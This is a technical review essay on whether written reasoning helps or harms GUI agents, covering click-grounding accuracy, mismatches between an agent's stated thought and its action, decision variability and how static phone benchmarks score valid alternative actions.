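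Tang and colleagues trained both models with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rose as the box came closer to the target. The reasoning model wrote 130 tokens per answer and the direct model 16. The reasoning model also earned a reward for using the right format, but this probably didn't cause its lower score, since adding a format reward to the direct model changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

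They list the untrained model at 88.8%, while Lu and colleagues list it at 82.6%. By the first score, training the model to reason seems to have brought no improvement. But the six-point difference between studies is as large as the effect of reasoning, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

Lu and colleagues' difference of 0.7 points is small enough to be chance. Their more interesting result came from training a model to shorten its reasoning and then drop it. In the shortening stage, the model sampled several answers to each question and received a length budget:

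L_budget = p × L_correct + (1 − p) × L_max

Here p is the share of the model's answers that were correct, L_correct is the average length of those correct answers, and L_max is the maximum length allowed. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and average 40 tokens, and the maximum is 200. The budget is then 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 80 tokens. A correct answer of 40 tokens earns a bonus of 0.75, and one of 120 tokens earns 0.25. Questions that the model often gets wrong have larger budgets, so it can reason longer about them.

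The table compares five training schedules of equal length. ScreenSpot-Pro is the harder of the two tests.

| Training | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 85.7 | 29.8 |
| No reasoning | 86.4 | 32.1 |
| Shortened reasoning | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| No reasoning, then the shortening stage | 87.7 | 31.6 |
| Shortened reasoning, then none | 89.5 | 33.5 |

The best model had practiced reasoning but answers without it, and it scored three points higher on ScreenSpot-v2 than the model that had never reasoned. This suggests that practice in reasoning doesn't simply damage a model's grounding. The practice may have taught the model something it could later use without writing it down, as may also happen in text worlds.

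Lu and colleagues' original reasoning model scored 17.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, about half their best model's score. Reasoning accounts for only part of that gap, because the original model had trained on just 136 examples. A model that still reasoned at length but trained on more data reached 29.8%.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on their phone and web tasks in three ways. Training on examples of long reasoning followed by actions reduced its grounding accuracy substantially. Training on the same actions without the reasoning reduced it slightly, and training only to find elements from their descriptions raised it a little.

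Their experiment with the switch is the clearest evidence that reasoning itself makes clicks less accurate, since the same weights produced both sets of answers. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote about 201 tokens with reasoning and about 77 without it, and even the shorter answers included a brief description of the action before the coordinates. The loss therefore came from writing more, and the experiment doesn't show that a few words before a click are harmful.

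### Long answers and hard targets

Yang and colleagues grouped answers on ScreenSpot-v2 by length, in 30-token ranges, and found that longer answers were less accurate on average. This was true both for the original models and for those fine-tuned on reasoning. The fine-tuned models wrote many answers of more than 250 tokens, which were especially inaccurate.

*GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on the original ScreenSpot with InfiGUI-R1-3B, a model trained to reason before it acts. Accuracy fell most when the target was text, which usually takes less interpretation than an icon.

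But a model may write more because a target is hard to find. Lu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as answers got longer, and they took the longer answers as a sign that the questions were getting harder. They used the length of the model's reasoning to pick difficult training examples.

Training can also create a link between length and error. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the score

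A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The usual version then divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in an answer with score A_i and length |o_i| gets a push proportional to A_i / |o_i|. For a wrong answer with a score of −1, that is −0.02 per token at 50 tokens but only −0.005 at 200. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token, and short correct answers get a stronger reward per token.

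Zhou and colleagues found that as training went on, wrong answers grew longer and correct ones shorter. They regard the extra length as a further cause of errors. But some of the correlation between length and error could equally be a by-product of training, which would make wrong answers longer even if length did no harm.

The models in the first table faced the same targets with and without reasoning, so hard targets can't explain the losses. But those comparisons don't show that 250 tokens reduce accuracy more than 100 do. To test that, researchers would have to compare long and short answers to the same target.

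### Is there anything to work out?

Tang and colleagues argue that grounding is a matter of perception. A person looking for a "Submit" button recognises it without reasoning step by step. Zhou and colleagues make the same point using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking.

This explains why reasoning might not help, but not why it does harm. Qu and colleagues offer a possible reason from their work on phone navigation. When a model reasoned, its repeated attempts at a step covered a wider range of actions, which hurt performance on steps it usually got right. A model that scores around 90% on ScreenSpot-v2 has many such cases and relatively few where reasoning could help.

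If a lack of steps is the problem, reasoning should help when an instruction requires some inference. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 390 targets on recorded web pages. Each target had a direct instruction (e.g. click the "Submit" button) and a relational one (e.g. click the button above "Email"). The three models all have seven billion parameters and descend from Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over runs with and without reasoning.

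| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0 | 35.0 |
| GTA1 | 92.8 | 65.8 |

Reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 follow relational instructions. For UI-TARS-1.5, it narrowed the gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49. On pages shown at 70% zoom, UI-TARS-1.5 followed 34% of relational instructions with reasoning and about 25% without it, a figure inferred from the published average. On direct instructions, reasoning could lead a model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right.

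GTA1 did worse with reasoning on both kinds of instruction. Its accuracy on relational instructions was 63.1% with reasoning and, by the same calculation, about 68.5% without. GTA1 had been trained with reinforcement learning to give only coordinates. It had no reasoning format, so Wang and colleagues adapted one from UI-TARS-1.5. They note that either the reinforcement learning or the coordinate-only format could have caused the drop in accuracy.

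Another problem with the perception argument is that ordinary grounding tests require more than perception. A ScreenSpot instruction may be just "close", and the model has to know that the X in the corner closes the window. Of the 82 errors that Tang and colleagues analysed on ScreenSpot-v2, 63 involved icons. They conclude that the main difficulty is understanding what symbols mean, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that grounding needs no reasoning. Lu and colleagues report that prompting the untrained 3-billion-parameter model to reason improved its results on ScreenSpot by about 6%.

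Such instructions may need only a brief inference. In *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in three ways on 12,000 filtered examples. The table shows its accuracy on ScreenSpot with the original instructions and with more descriptive ones written by a planning model.

| Training | Original instructions | Planner's instructions |
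|---|---|---|
| Imitation of answers only | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Imitation of reasoning and answers | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 83.9 | 83.6 |

Imitating example reasoning brought no gain, while the model that developed its own reasoning did best. Imitation may not have helped because the researchers showed GPT-4o mini the correct region before asking it to write the examples, so it could justify the answer without showing how to find it.

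The reinforcement-trained model earned a reward for keeping its output to 100 tokens or fewer. In the sample of answers the researchers read, it usually restated the instruction and then named the target. For example, when asked to play the next song, it wrote that it should click the right arrow icon, then gave the coordinates.

This is good evidence that a model can reason and still click accurately, but it doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model by reinforcement learning without reasoning. Tang and colleagues' experiment included such a model, and it scored 4.6 points higher than the one that reasoned.

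### Attention and the training loss

Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens compete with the image for attention, so the model draws less on the visual details it needs. They call this explanation likely but didn't measure attention.

Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They calculated how much of a model's context was text:

text ratio = (n_ins + n_think) / (n_img + n_ins + n_think)

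The three quantities are the numbers of tokens in the instruction, the reasoning and the image. Among screenshots with similar numbers of image tokens, a higher text ratio went with lower accuracy. But because n_img hardly varies among these screenshots, the ratio depends almost entirely on the length of the text. The result is therefore mostly the same correlation between length and accuracy, and hard targets could again be the cause.

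It is also doubtful that the reasoning simply crowds out the screenshot, because the screenshot takes up far more tokens. Qwen2.5-VL turns each square of 28 by 28 pixels into one token, so a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels takes up about 1,300 tokens, ten times the 130 tokens of reasoning in Tang and colleagues' experiment. The reasoning could still have an outsized influence, because a model doesn't spread its attention evenly. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with rows of dots in their file-system task.

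A later version of the *GUI-Libra* models is evidence against a fixed loss of accuracy per token. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model was right 83.4% of the time with reasoning and 83.2% without, although its answers averaged 206 tokens with reasoning and 59 without. The larger model did slightly better with reasoning (89.3% against 88.5%). If more text always took attention away from the image, these models should have lost accuracy too. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that contained reasoning, so the models had more training with reasoning than without it.

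Yang and colleagues put more weight on the way models learn from examples. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the training loss averages the errors on all the tokens in an answer:

L = −[log π(c | x) + log π(a | x, c) + log π(g | x, c, a)] / (|c| + |a| + |g|)

Here x is the input, c the reasoning, a the description of the action and g the coordinates. Suppose an answer has 210 tokens of reasoning, like their average example, 60 of description and 10 of coordinates. The coordinates would make up about 4% of the tokens, compared with 14% without the reasoning. The model could therefore reduce its loss considerably by learning to write like the examples, even if its clicks got worse.

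Yang and colleagues tested whether the training loss was responsible by giving extra weight to the action and coordinate tokens. Accuracy improved by one to two and a half points both with and without reasoning. But the gap between reasoning and direct answers only narrowed from 5.6 to 4.8 points for the smaller model, and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the larger one. The training loss therefore seems to explain only a small part of the lost accuracy. It also can't directly explain the result of Tang and colleagues, whose models learned from rewards rather than by imitating written reasoning.

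### From words to coordinates

Another possible problem is that words are a poor way to work out a coordinate. A model can reason that it needs the blue square on the shirt's page, but however well it describes the square, it still has to get the square's coordinates from the image.

*GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested a prompt that made Qwen2.5-VL-7B break down the spatial relation in an instruction before answering. The prompt raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. In some cases, the model named the relation correctly in its reasoning and then gave the wrong coordinates. Wang and colleagues describe similar failures, in which a model named the right element and then made up a location for it, but they don't report how common these were.

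In *GUI-Primitives*, the only remedy that worked was set-of-mark labels, which mean the model doesn't have to produce a coordinate. This is consistent with coordinates being the obstacle, but the labels also remove much of the visual problem. The researchers place the failure closer to perception than to reasoning in language, though they infer this from which remedies failed and did not observe it inside the model.

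Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial exception. In the phone study by Zhang, Gao and Xu, reasoning improved its centre-point clicks, though it still missed most targets. So reasoning doesn't always make coordinates less accurate, even when the model has to write them out.

The size of the loss also seems to depend on the model, since two of the three large Qwen3-VL models lost almost nothing on ScreenSpot-Pro in their thinking versions. Anyone who attributes the loss to coordinates alone would have to explain why coordinates are so much less of an obstacle for these two models.

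### Taking a closer look

If the problem is seeing the target clearly, looking at the screen again should help more than further reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points when they displayed web pages at 70% of their normal size. Some clicks landed where the target had been at full size, which suggests that the models partly relied on remembered positions.

Unlike reasoning, zooming in makes clicks more accurate. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* reports this gain from running a model again on a cropped part of the screenshot, which takes several passes for each click. The paper's controlled experiments indicate that models already understand the target elements well enough, but can't keep a stable focus on them in a crowded, high-resolution image. *BAMI* attributes errors on ScreenSpot-Pro to high resolution and intricate elements,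 and addresses them by narrowing the view in stages and choosing between candidate targets.

Both findings favour a visual explanation for grounding errors in general, but neither shows that reasoning makes a model's focus less stable, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

Newer methods combine reasoning with repeated looks at the screen. *Chain-of-Ground* (2025) passes a proposed location through two or three rounds of grounding, sometimes with a different model in each round. *LookAgain* (2026) has the model give a coordinate, then examine the area around it and correct the answer if necessary. Each round of reasoning starts from a specific guess and a new view of the screen, whereas ordinary chain of thought adds only text before the click. A crop also shows the target in more detail, and another round gives the model a second attempt, so better accuracy would not by itself show that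 the reasoning helped.

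## Why does a good line of reasoning not always lead to the right action?

An agent that reasons correctly can still fail in ways other than missing the target. One is reasoning-action mismatch, where the agent takes a different action from the one its written reasoning calls for. Some agents, for example, write that they will tap a button but scroll or open a different app instead. Reasoning can also make an agent less consistent, because its reasoning may differ each time it attempts the same step. Researchers have measured both problems on phone screens.

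### Comparing the thought with the action

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested six phone agents on three static datasets. A separate model read each agent's thought, along with the screenshot and the history, and gave the action that the thought implied. The researchers then compared both this implied action and the agent's actual action with the one recorded in the dataset.

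Let c be the thought, f(c) the action it implies, a the action taken and a* the recorded action. Two kinds of gap are possible:

- execution gap: f(c) = a* but a ≠ a* (right thought, wrong action)
- reasoning gap: f(c) ≠ a* but a = a* (wrong thought, right action)

The table shows how often each occurred, as a percentage of all steps, with the execution gap first.

| Model | AitZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl, high-level |
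|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap was the larger of the two gaps in 14 of the 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, GUI-Owl-7B on the Chinese apps of CAGUI, the thought was right on 80% of steps, but the action was right on only 61%.

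Some of these execution gaps are probably missed clicks. If an agent decides to tap the search button and misses, the separate model may find the button and count the thought as correct. That model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, was trained on Chinese apps and got 91% of CAGUI's steps right, so it may have been better than GUI-Owl at finding buttons on CAGUI.

The evaluator also made mistakes. Dong and colleagues checked it against human judgments and found that it was right 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent and dataset. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, its error rate was 21%, about the same as the execution gap it reported. The check covered only the 1,431 of 1,800 sampled steps on which two annotators reached the same clear verdict, so the evaluator may have been less reliable on the rest.

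Strict matching can register a reasoning gap when the thought and the action differ only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for podcasts in the New York Times app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back button instead. The recorded user had done the same, so the action counted as right but the thought as wrong, although the agent had clearly decided to go back.

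AgentCPM-GUI-8B had the larger reasoning gap on two of the datasets. Dong and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts from screen to action that partly bypassed its own reasoning. Similarly, trained ALFWorld agents often kept to their original action when given conflicting reasoning.

They also report that both gaps shrink steadily as UI-TARS grows from 2 to 72 billion parameters, but that the largest version still has an execution gap above 10% on AndroidControl. These claims are hard to reconcile with the 9.2% they report for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The safest conclusion is that larger models still have the problem.

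### Do mismatches cause the failures?

Qu and colleagues looked for mismatches between thought and action in 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B. Three other models each read the thought and proposed an action 32 times, and a majority vote determined which action followed from the thought. The agent's action matched the recorded action on 73.7% of the steps where its thought and action agreed, and on 18.3% of the steps where they didn't.

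Qu and colleagues then sorted 108 of the mismatches by hand. In 66 of them (61%), the agent took a different type of action from the one in its thought. In 40 (37%), it chose the right type but the wrong target, which they mostly attribute to grounding. The other two were invalid actions. Inaccurate clicking therefore can't explain most of these mismatches.

Much of the difference between 73.7% and 18.3% is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence that mismatches cause failures than it appears. Suppose an agent's thoughts are right 74% of the time and mismatches occur at random. When the agent follows its thoughts, it succeeds 74% of the time. When it departs from a right thought, it fails, because only one action counts as correct. It can succeed on a mismatched step only if the thought was wrong, so its success rate on those steps is at most 26%. Random mismatches would therefore produce a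 gap of at least 48 points.

The comparison also doesn't show how many failures would disappear if the agent always followed its thoughts. In some of the 2,037 failures where the action didn't match the thought, the thought was probably wrong too, perhaps because an unfamiliar screen confused the model throughout. And in 456 cases the agent succeeded with an action that didn't match its thought, so following the thought would have made things worse.

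Errors in detecting mismatches add to the uncertainty. On 648 hand-labelled steps, the voting method wrongly flagged 16% of the consistent ones and missed 5% of the real mismatches. If its error rates were the same in the main analysis, only about 12% of the steps were real mismatches, half of the 25% it flagged. Most false alarms would also have to be on failed steps, because otherwise more of the flagged steps would have succeeded. This could happen if the voting models, which saw the screen, chose the most sensible action whenever a thought was vague. A wrong action would then count as a mismatch partly because it was wrong.

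### Keeping the thought fixed

A better test of cause is to keep a correct thought unchanged and see what the model does next. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PACT* with a phone agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. They found 23 opening steps in AndroidControl where the agent stated a correct plan, such as tapping a visible button, but then issued a command to launch an app. They gave the model the same screenshot, instruction and thought, and let it write only the action.

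On this second try, the original agent got 13 of the 23 steps right, so many of the mismatches were not consistent. After further training aimed at mismatches, the agent got all 23 right. The thoughts were identical in both cases, so the original agent's failures came from turning the thought into an action. This is clear evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers chose only steps the agent had already failed on.

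Reinforcement learning usually penalises every token of a failed answer, so when the plan was right and the action wrong, it also discourages the correct plan. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues removed the penalty from the words that stated the plan and trained the model to prefer the recorded action after the same thought.

The new agent completed 80 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, compared with 70 for an agent trained in the ordinary way. On OSWorld it completed 163 of 369, compared with 151. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The agent also became better at grounding (96.0% against 91.8% on the phone part of ScreenSpot-v2), so the gains may not all come from fewer mismatches.

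Agreement between thought and action is also a poor goal in itself, since an agent can plan the wrong tap and carry it out faithfully. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, reward agreement alongside correctness:

r = λ R_match + (1 − λ) R_agree

R_match scores the action against the recorded one, R_agree scores it against the thought, and λ sets the balance between them. Cai and colleagues object to rewards like R_agree because they don't specify whether the model should change its thought or its action. R_match helps because it favours answers whose action is also correct.

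Agreement can fall without reducing the number of tasks an agent completes. Cai and colleagues trained one comparison agent to prefer the recorded action after a failed answer, whether or not the thought had been right. On AndroidControl's high-level instructions, agreement fell from 83.7% to 80.0%, but the agent completed 71 AndroidWorld tasks, one more than the original.

### Different thoughts on different attempts

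An agent can act in line with its thoughts and still be unreliable if those thoughts change from one attempt to the next. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, GUI-Owl-7B had to search for hotels in London. On one attempt, it noted that the search box already contained the query and pressed Enter. On another, it noted that it was looking at search results and scrolled down. Each action suited its thought, but only scrolling matched the recorded user's action.

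To measure this kind of variation, Qu and colleagues sampled many attempts at the same step and grouped them into decisions. Clicks that landed close together counted as one decision. If p_k is the share of attempts that ended in decision k, and d* is the recorded decision, then

decision diversity = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

decision stability = p(d*)

Diversity is the entropy of the decisions, a measure of how widely they are spread. Stability is the probability of the correct one.

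Suppose an agent without reasoning taps the right button on 90% of attempts and a wrong one on 10%. Its stability is 0.9 and its diversity, using natural logarithms, is about 0.33. With reasoning, it taps the right button on 70% of attempts, taps a wrong one on 20%, and scrolls on 10%. Stability falls to 0.7 and diversity rises to about 0.80. The two measures don't always move in opposite directions. For example, an agent that taps the same wrong button every time scores zero on both.

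The study took 512 samples at each of its 3,438 steps, with and without reasoning. The table shows the number of steps on which reasoning changed both measures, excluding steps where the change in diversity was negligible.

| Effect of reasoning | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse, more stable | 208 | 349 |
| More diverse, less stable | 362 | 832 |
| Less diverse, more stable | 75 | 81 |
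| Less diverse, less stable | 54 | 72 |

Reasoning mostly made decisions more diverse, and when it did, stability fell about two-thirds of the time. The steps that got worse were mainly ones the model usually got right without reasoning. The counts changed little when the researchers varied how close two clicks had to be to be treated as the same decision.

Most of the variation in a model's actions seems to come from its thoughts. When Qu and colleagues gave a model one of its saved thoughts and sampled only the action, on most steps it chose the same action almost every time. On a few steps the action still varied, and on those steps it can fail to match the thought.

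### One attempt or eight

More varied decisions are a disadvantage when an agent has one attempt and can be an advantage when it has several. Pass@k is the share of cases where at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a step has stability θ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − θ)^k

In a hypothetical example with two steps, a model without reasoning always gets the first right and the second wrong, so it averages 50% however many attempts it has. With reasoning, its stability (the chance that a single attempt is correct) is 0.7 on the first step and 0.2 on the second, an average of 45%. With eight attempts, its chance of at least one success is nearly 100% on the first step and 83% on the second, an average of about 92%.

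Qu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they sampled repeated attempts. Reasoning did worse on a single attempt, as in their comparisons with thinking on and off, but the gap closed with more attempts, and reasoning was ahead by eight (Pass@8).

This shows that reasoning makes the correct action appear among the agent's attempts on more steps, but not that the agent would choose it. Pass@8 counts a step as correct if any of eight attempts is correct, so the agent would still need a way to pick out the right one. Even random tapping would score better with more attempts. On a real phone, the agent's first attempt also takes effect. The agent can usually go back after opening the wrong menu, but not after sending a message to the wrong person.

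### Are text worlds more forgiving?

The evidence is mixed on whether mismatches between reasoning and action are rarer in text worlds than in graphical interfaces. They should be, because an agent can copy a text command from its thought but not a click coordinate.

The most favourable result comes from the text maze of Okcu and colleagues. They made gpt-oss-20b choose a move at the last point they checked in its reasoning, and in all 1,276 decisions the model went on to make that move. However, the model had only four possible moves, and the test compared two of its choices without checking whether the written reasoning named that move.

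The model also doesn't seem to have chosen its moves by copying them from its written reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the reasoning committed to a move in words. The model had almost always settled on its choice before that point, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

Both kinds of problem also occurred in the maze. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. In 66 of 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, its answers to questions about the maze remained entirely correct. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved that way.

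*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in another text task. Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payouts. Its instructions were to calculate a score for each button, adding a bonus to the average payout of buttons it had rarely tried, and then to act on the scores. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but even when they were correct, it chose that button only 21% of the time. More often (58%), it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

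An easy command format is not enough to ensure the right action, since the model failed even when it could have copied the button's name into its answer. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model produced the correct scores but never concluded from them which button to press.

*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options. When its reasoning was correct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct option 41.6% of the time, and a version trained to read scientific papers did so 50.3% of the time. Random choice would be correct 33% of the time.

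On phones, by contrast, the agents in Dong and colleagues' study turned between 73% and 97% of their correct thoughts into correct actions. Text commands therefore don't guarantee a close link between thought and action. But these results don't show that agents act on their reasoning more reliably on phones than in text, because the models and tasks differ and the button-choosing tasks were designed to expose this weakness.

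The kinds of mismatch between thought and action on phones are another reason to doubt that copying makes the main difference. Most of the mismatches that Qu and colleagues sorted by hand involved the type of action, even though an agent could copy "click" or "scroll" straight from its thought. Numbered labels on the screen might prevent some of the wrong targets, but they would not help an agent that writes "tap" and then scrolls.

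Text games penalize varied decisions less than static phone benchmarks do. The ReAct agent looking for a knife visited eleven places before it found one and still completed the task. A static phone benchmark would have counted each departure from the recorded route as an error.

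## Do the benchmarks hide some of the benefit?

Many of the reported losses from reasoning come from static benchmarks, which accept only one action at each step. If reasoning leads an agent to a different action that would also have worked, the benchmark counts an error. This does happen, and it makes reasoning look worse than it is. But some models also complete fewer tasks with reasoning on AndroidWorld, where any route to the goal counts, so this scoring can't explain all of the losses.

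### One recorded action, several valid ones

Suppose an agent has to switch a phone to dark mode. The person who recorded the task opened the settings app and tapped "Display". The agent taps the search box instead, planning to type "dark mode". Both routes work, but a static benchmark marks the agent's tap wrong because it differs from the recorded one. The benchmark then shows the next recorded screen, the display menu, so the agent can't finish its own route. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) objects that this scoring tests how well an agent imitates one route and ignores its ability to recover from a detour.

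Phone tasks can often be completed in more than one way. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) took 508 tasks from existing datasets and had two language models propose every action that could reasonably help at each step. Human annotators added missing actions and removed bad ones, settling each list by a majority of three. The 4,173 screens averaged 2.95 valid actions each. Accepting only the recorded action lowered agents' scores by up to 16 points.

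Im and colleagues also calculate that a benchmark that accepts only one action has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That figure (1 − 1/2.95) assumes that agents are equally likely to choose any of the valid actions. Real agents probably favour the most obvious action, which is often the recorded one, so the true rate should be lower.

This kind of scoring lowers results both with and without reasoning. It hides a benefit only if reasoning makes an agent choose valid actions that the benchmark didn't record more often. That is plausible, because Qu and colleagues found that reasoning made phone agents' decisions more varied, which also helped them catch up when they had eight attempts. But an unusual action may be wrong, and someone has to look at the screen to tell whether it is.

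### The 67 cases that Claude lost

Zhang, Gao and Xu did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AndroidControl. They found 67 cases that Claude got right without thinking mode and wrong with it, and sorted the errors by hand. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Source of the error | What went wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | It rejected a valid action | 32 | 47.8% |
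| Benchmark | It didn't show what had happened on earlier screens | 10 | 14.9% |
| Benchmark | The instruction was unclear | 8 | 11.9% |
| Model | It misread the screen | 7 | 10.5% |
| Model | Its answer contradicted its reasoning | 6 | 8.9% |
| Model | Other errors | 4 | 6.0% |

By this count, the benchmark was responsible for 74.6% of the errors and the model for 25.4%.

In one case, Claude was looking for street art on Pinterest, and the instruction for the step was to click the search icon. The recorded user had tapped a small icon at the top of the screen. With thinking on, Claude first decided to tap that icon, then noticed a "Search" tab at the bottom and tapped that instead. The researchers consider both taps correct, though a stricter judge might say the instruction meant the icon.

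In another case, the task was to create a slide from a flash card template. The slide already existed, so the recorded answer was to report success. But the agent's history listed earlier taps as coordinates, and the current screen didn't show that the slide was new, so Claude reasoned that it still had to add one. An agent that kept its earlier thoughts or screenshots might have avoided this mistake.

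One error attributed to Claude might also have been harmless on a real phone. When it had to find trainers on Amazon while another app was open, it decided to go to the home screen first. The researchers called this a hallucination because their list of permitted actions didn't include going home. On a phone that allowed it, this would have added one step.

Claude did better overall on AndroidControl with thinking, so the review doesn't explain an overall loss. The published percentages imply 500 cases in each of four set-ups, or 2,000 in total. With thinking, 113 cases went from failing to passing and 67 went from passing to failing, a net improvement of 2.3 percentage points. Counting the 32 rejected valid actions as correct would raise this to 3.9 points, and counting all 50 benchmark-related cases as correct would raise it to 4.8.

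Even these corrected figures are rough, because the researchers sorted only the losses. Some of the 113 gains may have occurred because the benchmark rejected a valid action that Claude took without thinking, which would make the true benefit smaller. In about 870 other cases, the benchmark marked Claude's answer wrong both with and without thinking. If thinking produced more of the valid actions among those, the true benefit would be larger.

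### What a static score can guarantee

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues use a formula to show how a static score relates to success on whole tasks:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The terms are:

- J is the probability that the agent completes a task.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the static score, meaning the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action on a recorded screen.
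- η is the average probability that it takes a different valid action there.
- C measures how far the agent strays from the recorded screens. At each step, one can divide the probability that the agent reaches a given screen by that screen's share of the dataset. C is the largest such ratio, and it can't be lower than 1.

On a recorded screen, the agent takes a valid action with probability M + η, so it makes a mistake with probability 1 − M − η. On the screens it reaches by itself, the probability of a mistake at any step is at most C times as high. Adding this limit over H steps gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one mistake. The formula assumes that the agent fails only if it makes a mistake, and that it never reaches a screen missing from the dataset.

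Suppose two agents both have a static score of 0.6 on a task that takes up to ten steps, and C is 1. The first has an η of 0.35, so it makes a mistake on only 5% of steps, and the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%. The second has an η of 0, so its lower bound is 1 − 10 × 0.4 = −3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be negative.

Suppose that reasoning leads the first agent to replace some recorded actions with other valid ones, so that M falls to 0.55 and η rises to 0.40. The five-point drop in its static score would make reasoning look harmful, even though the guarantee stays at 50%.

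This shows how a benchmark could hide a benefit, but it doesn't show that any benchmark does, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure η with and without reasoning. The guarantee is also sensitive to C, falling from 50% to zero when C rises from 1 to 2. And it doesn't account for an agent that notices a mistake and corrects it.

Static scores are still informative. Across copies of the *GUI-Libra* models saved during reinforcement learning, scores on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld had a correlation of 0.89 when training included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and 0.63 when it didn't. But these models were all learning to reason before acting, so static scores could still be misleading when comparing an agent that reasons with one that doesn't.

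### Wrong labels

Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the recorded actions in AndroidControl have the wrong type or coordinates. This is also a problem for their formula, which relies on the recorded action being valid.

Wrong labels lower the score of any agent that acts correctly. If a fifth of the labels don't match any sensible action, an agent that is right on 70% of steps scores 56%, and one that is right on 75% scores 60%. The five-point benefit shrinks to four points but doesn't become a loss.

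Label errors could reverse a comparison only if they affected the two modes differently. This might happen if a model had trained on the same dataset and learned to reproduce its mistakes when answering directly, while reasoning led it to the sensible action. None of the studies covered here tested for this.

### The same models on recorded and running phones

Testing the same models on both kinds of benchmark is a more direct check. In *GTA1*, Yan Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl, with and without thinking. The two versions did about equally well at grounding on AndroidControl's test screens, but on AndroidWorld, thinking raised the success rate from 39% to 44%.

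*GTA1* attributes the gain to the live task's richer prompt, which contains the overall goal, the history and the current instruction. In pure grounding tests, where the model has much less to think about, training it to think changed accuracy by −3.2 to +0.8 points.

The AndroidWorld gain amounts to about six of the 116 tasks, which could easily be chance. The AndroidControl comparison measured only grounding, so it would miss any improvement thinking may have made in the choice of action. The contrast between the two results therefore isn't evidence that AndroidControl rejected valid actions.

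*GUI-Libra*, by a different group, offers a better comparison because Rui Yang and colleagues corrected the labels and then scored the whole action. The table shows results in per cent for their smallest model, with three billion parameters. MM-Mind2Web is a static test on web pages.

| Training and use | MM-Mind2Web | AndroidControl, high-level | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, reasoning on | 32.0 | 44.5 | 13.0 |
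| Imitation, reasoning off | 37.1 | 42.7 | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning added, reasoning on | 42.7 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning added, reasoning off | 42.5 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Both kinds of training without reasoning | 43.4 | 48.7 | 12.2 |

After imitation training, switching reasoning off raised the web score by five points but lowered success on AndroidWorld by a third. Someone with only the web results would have concluded that reasoning was harmful.

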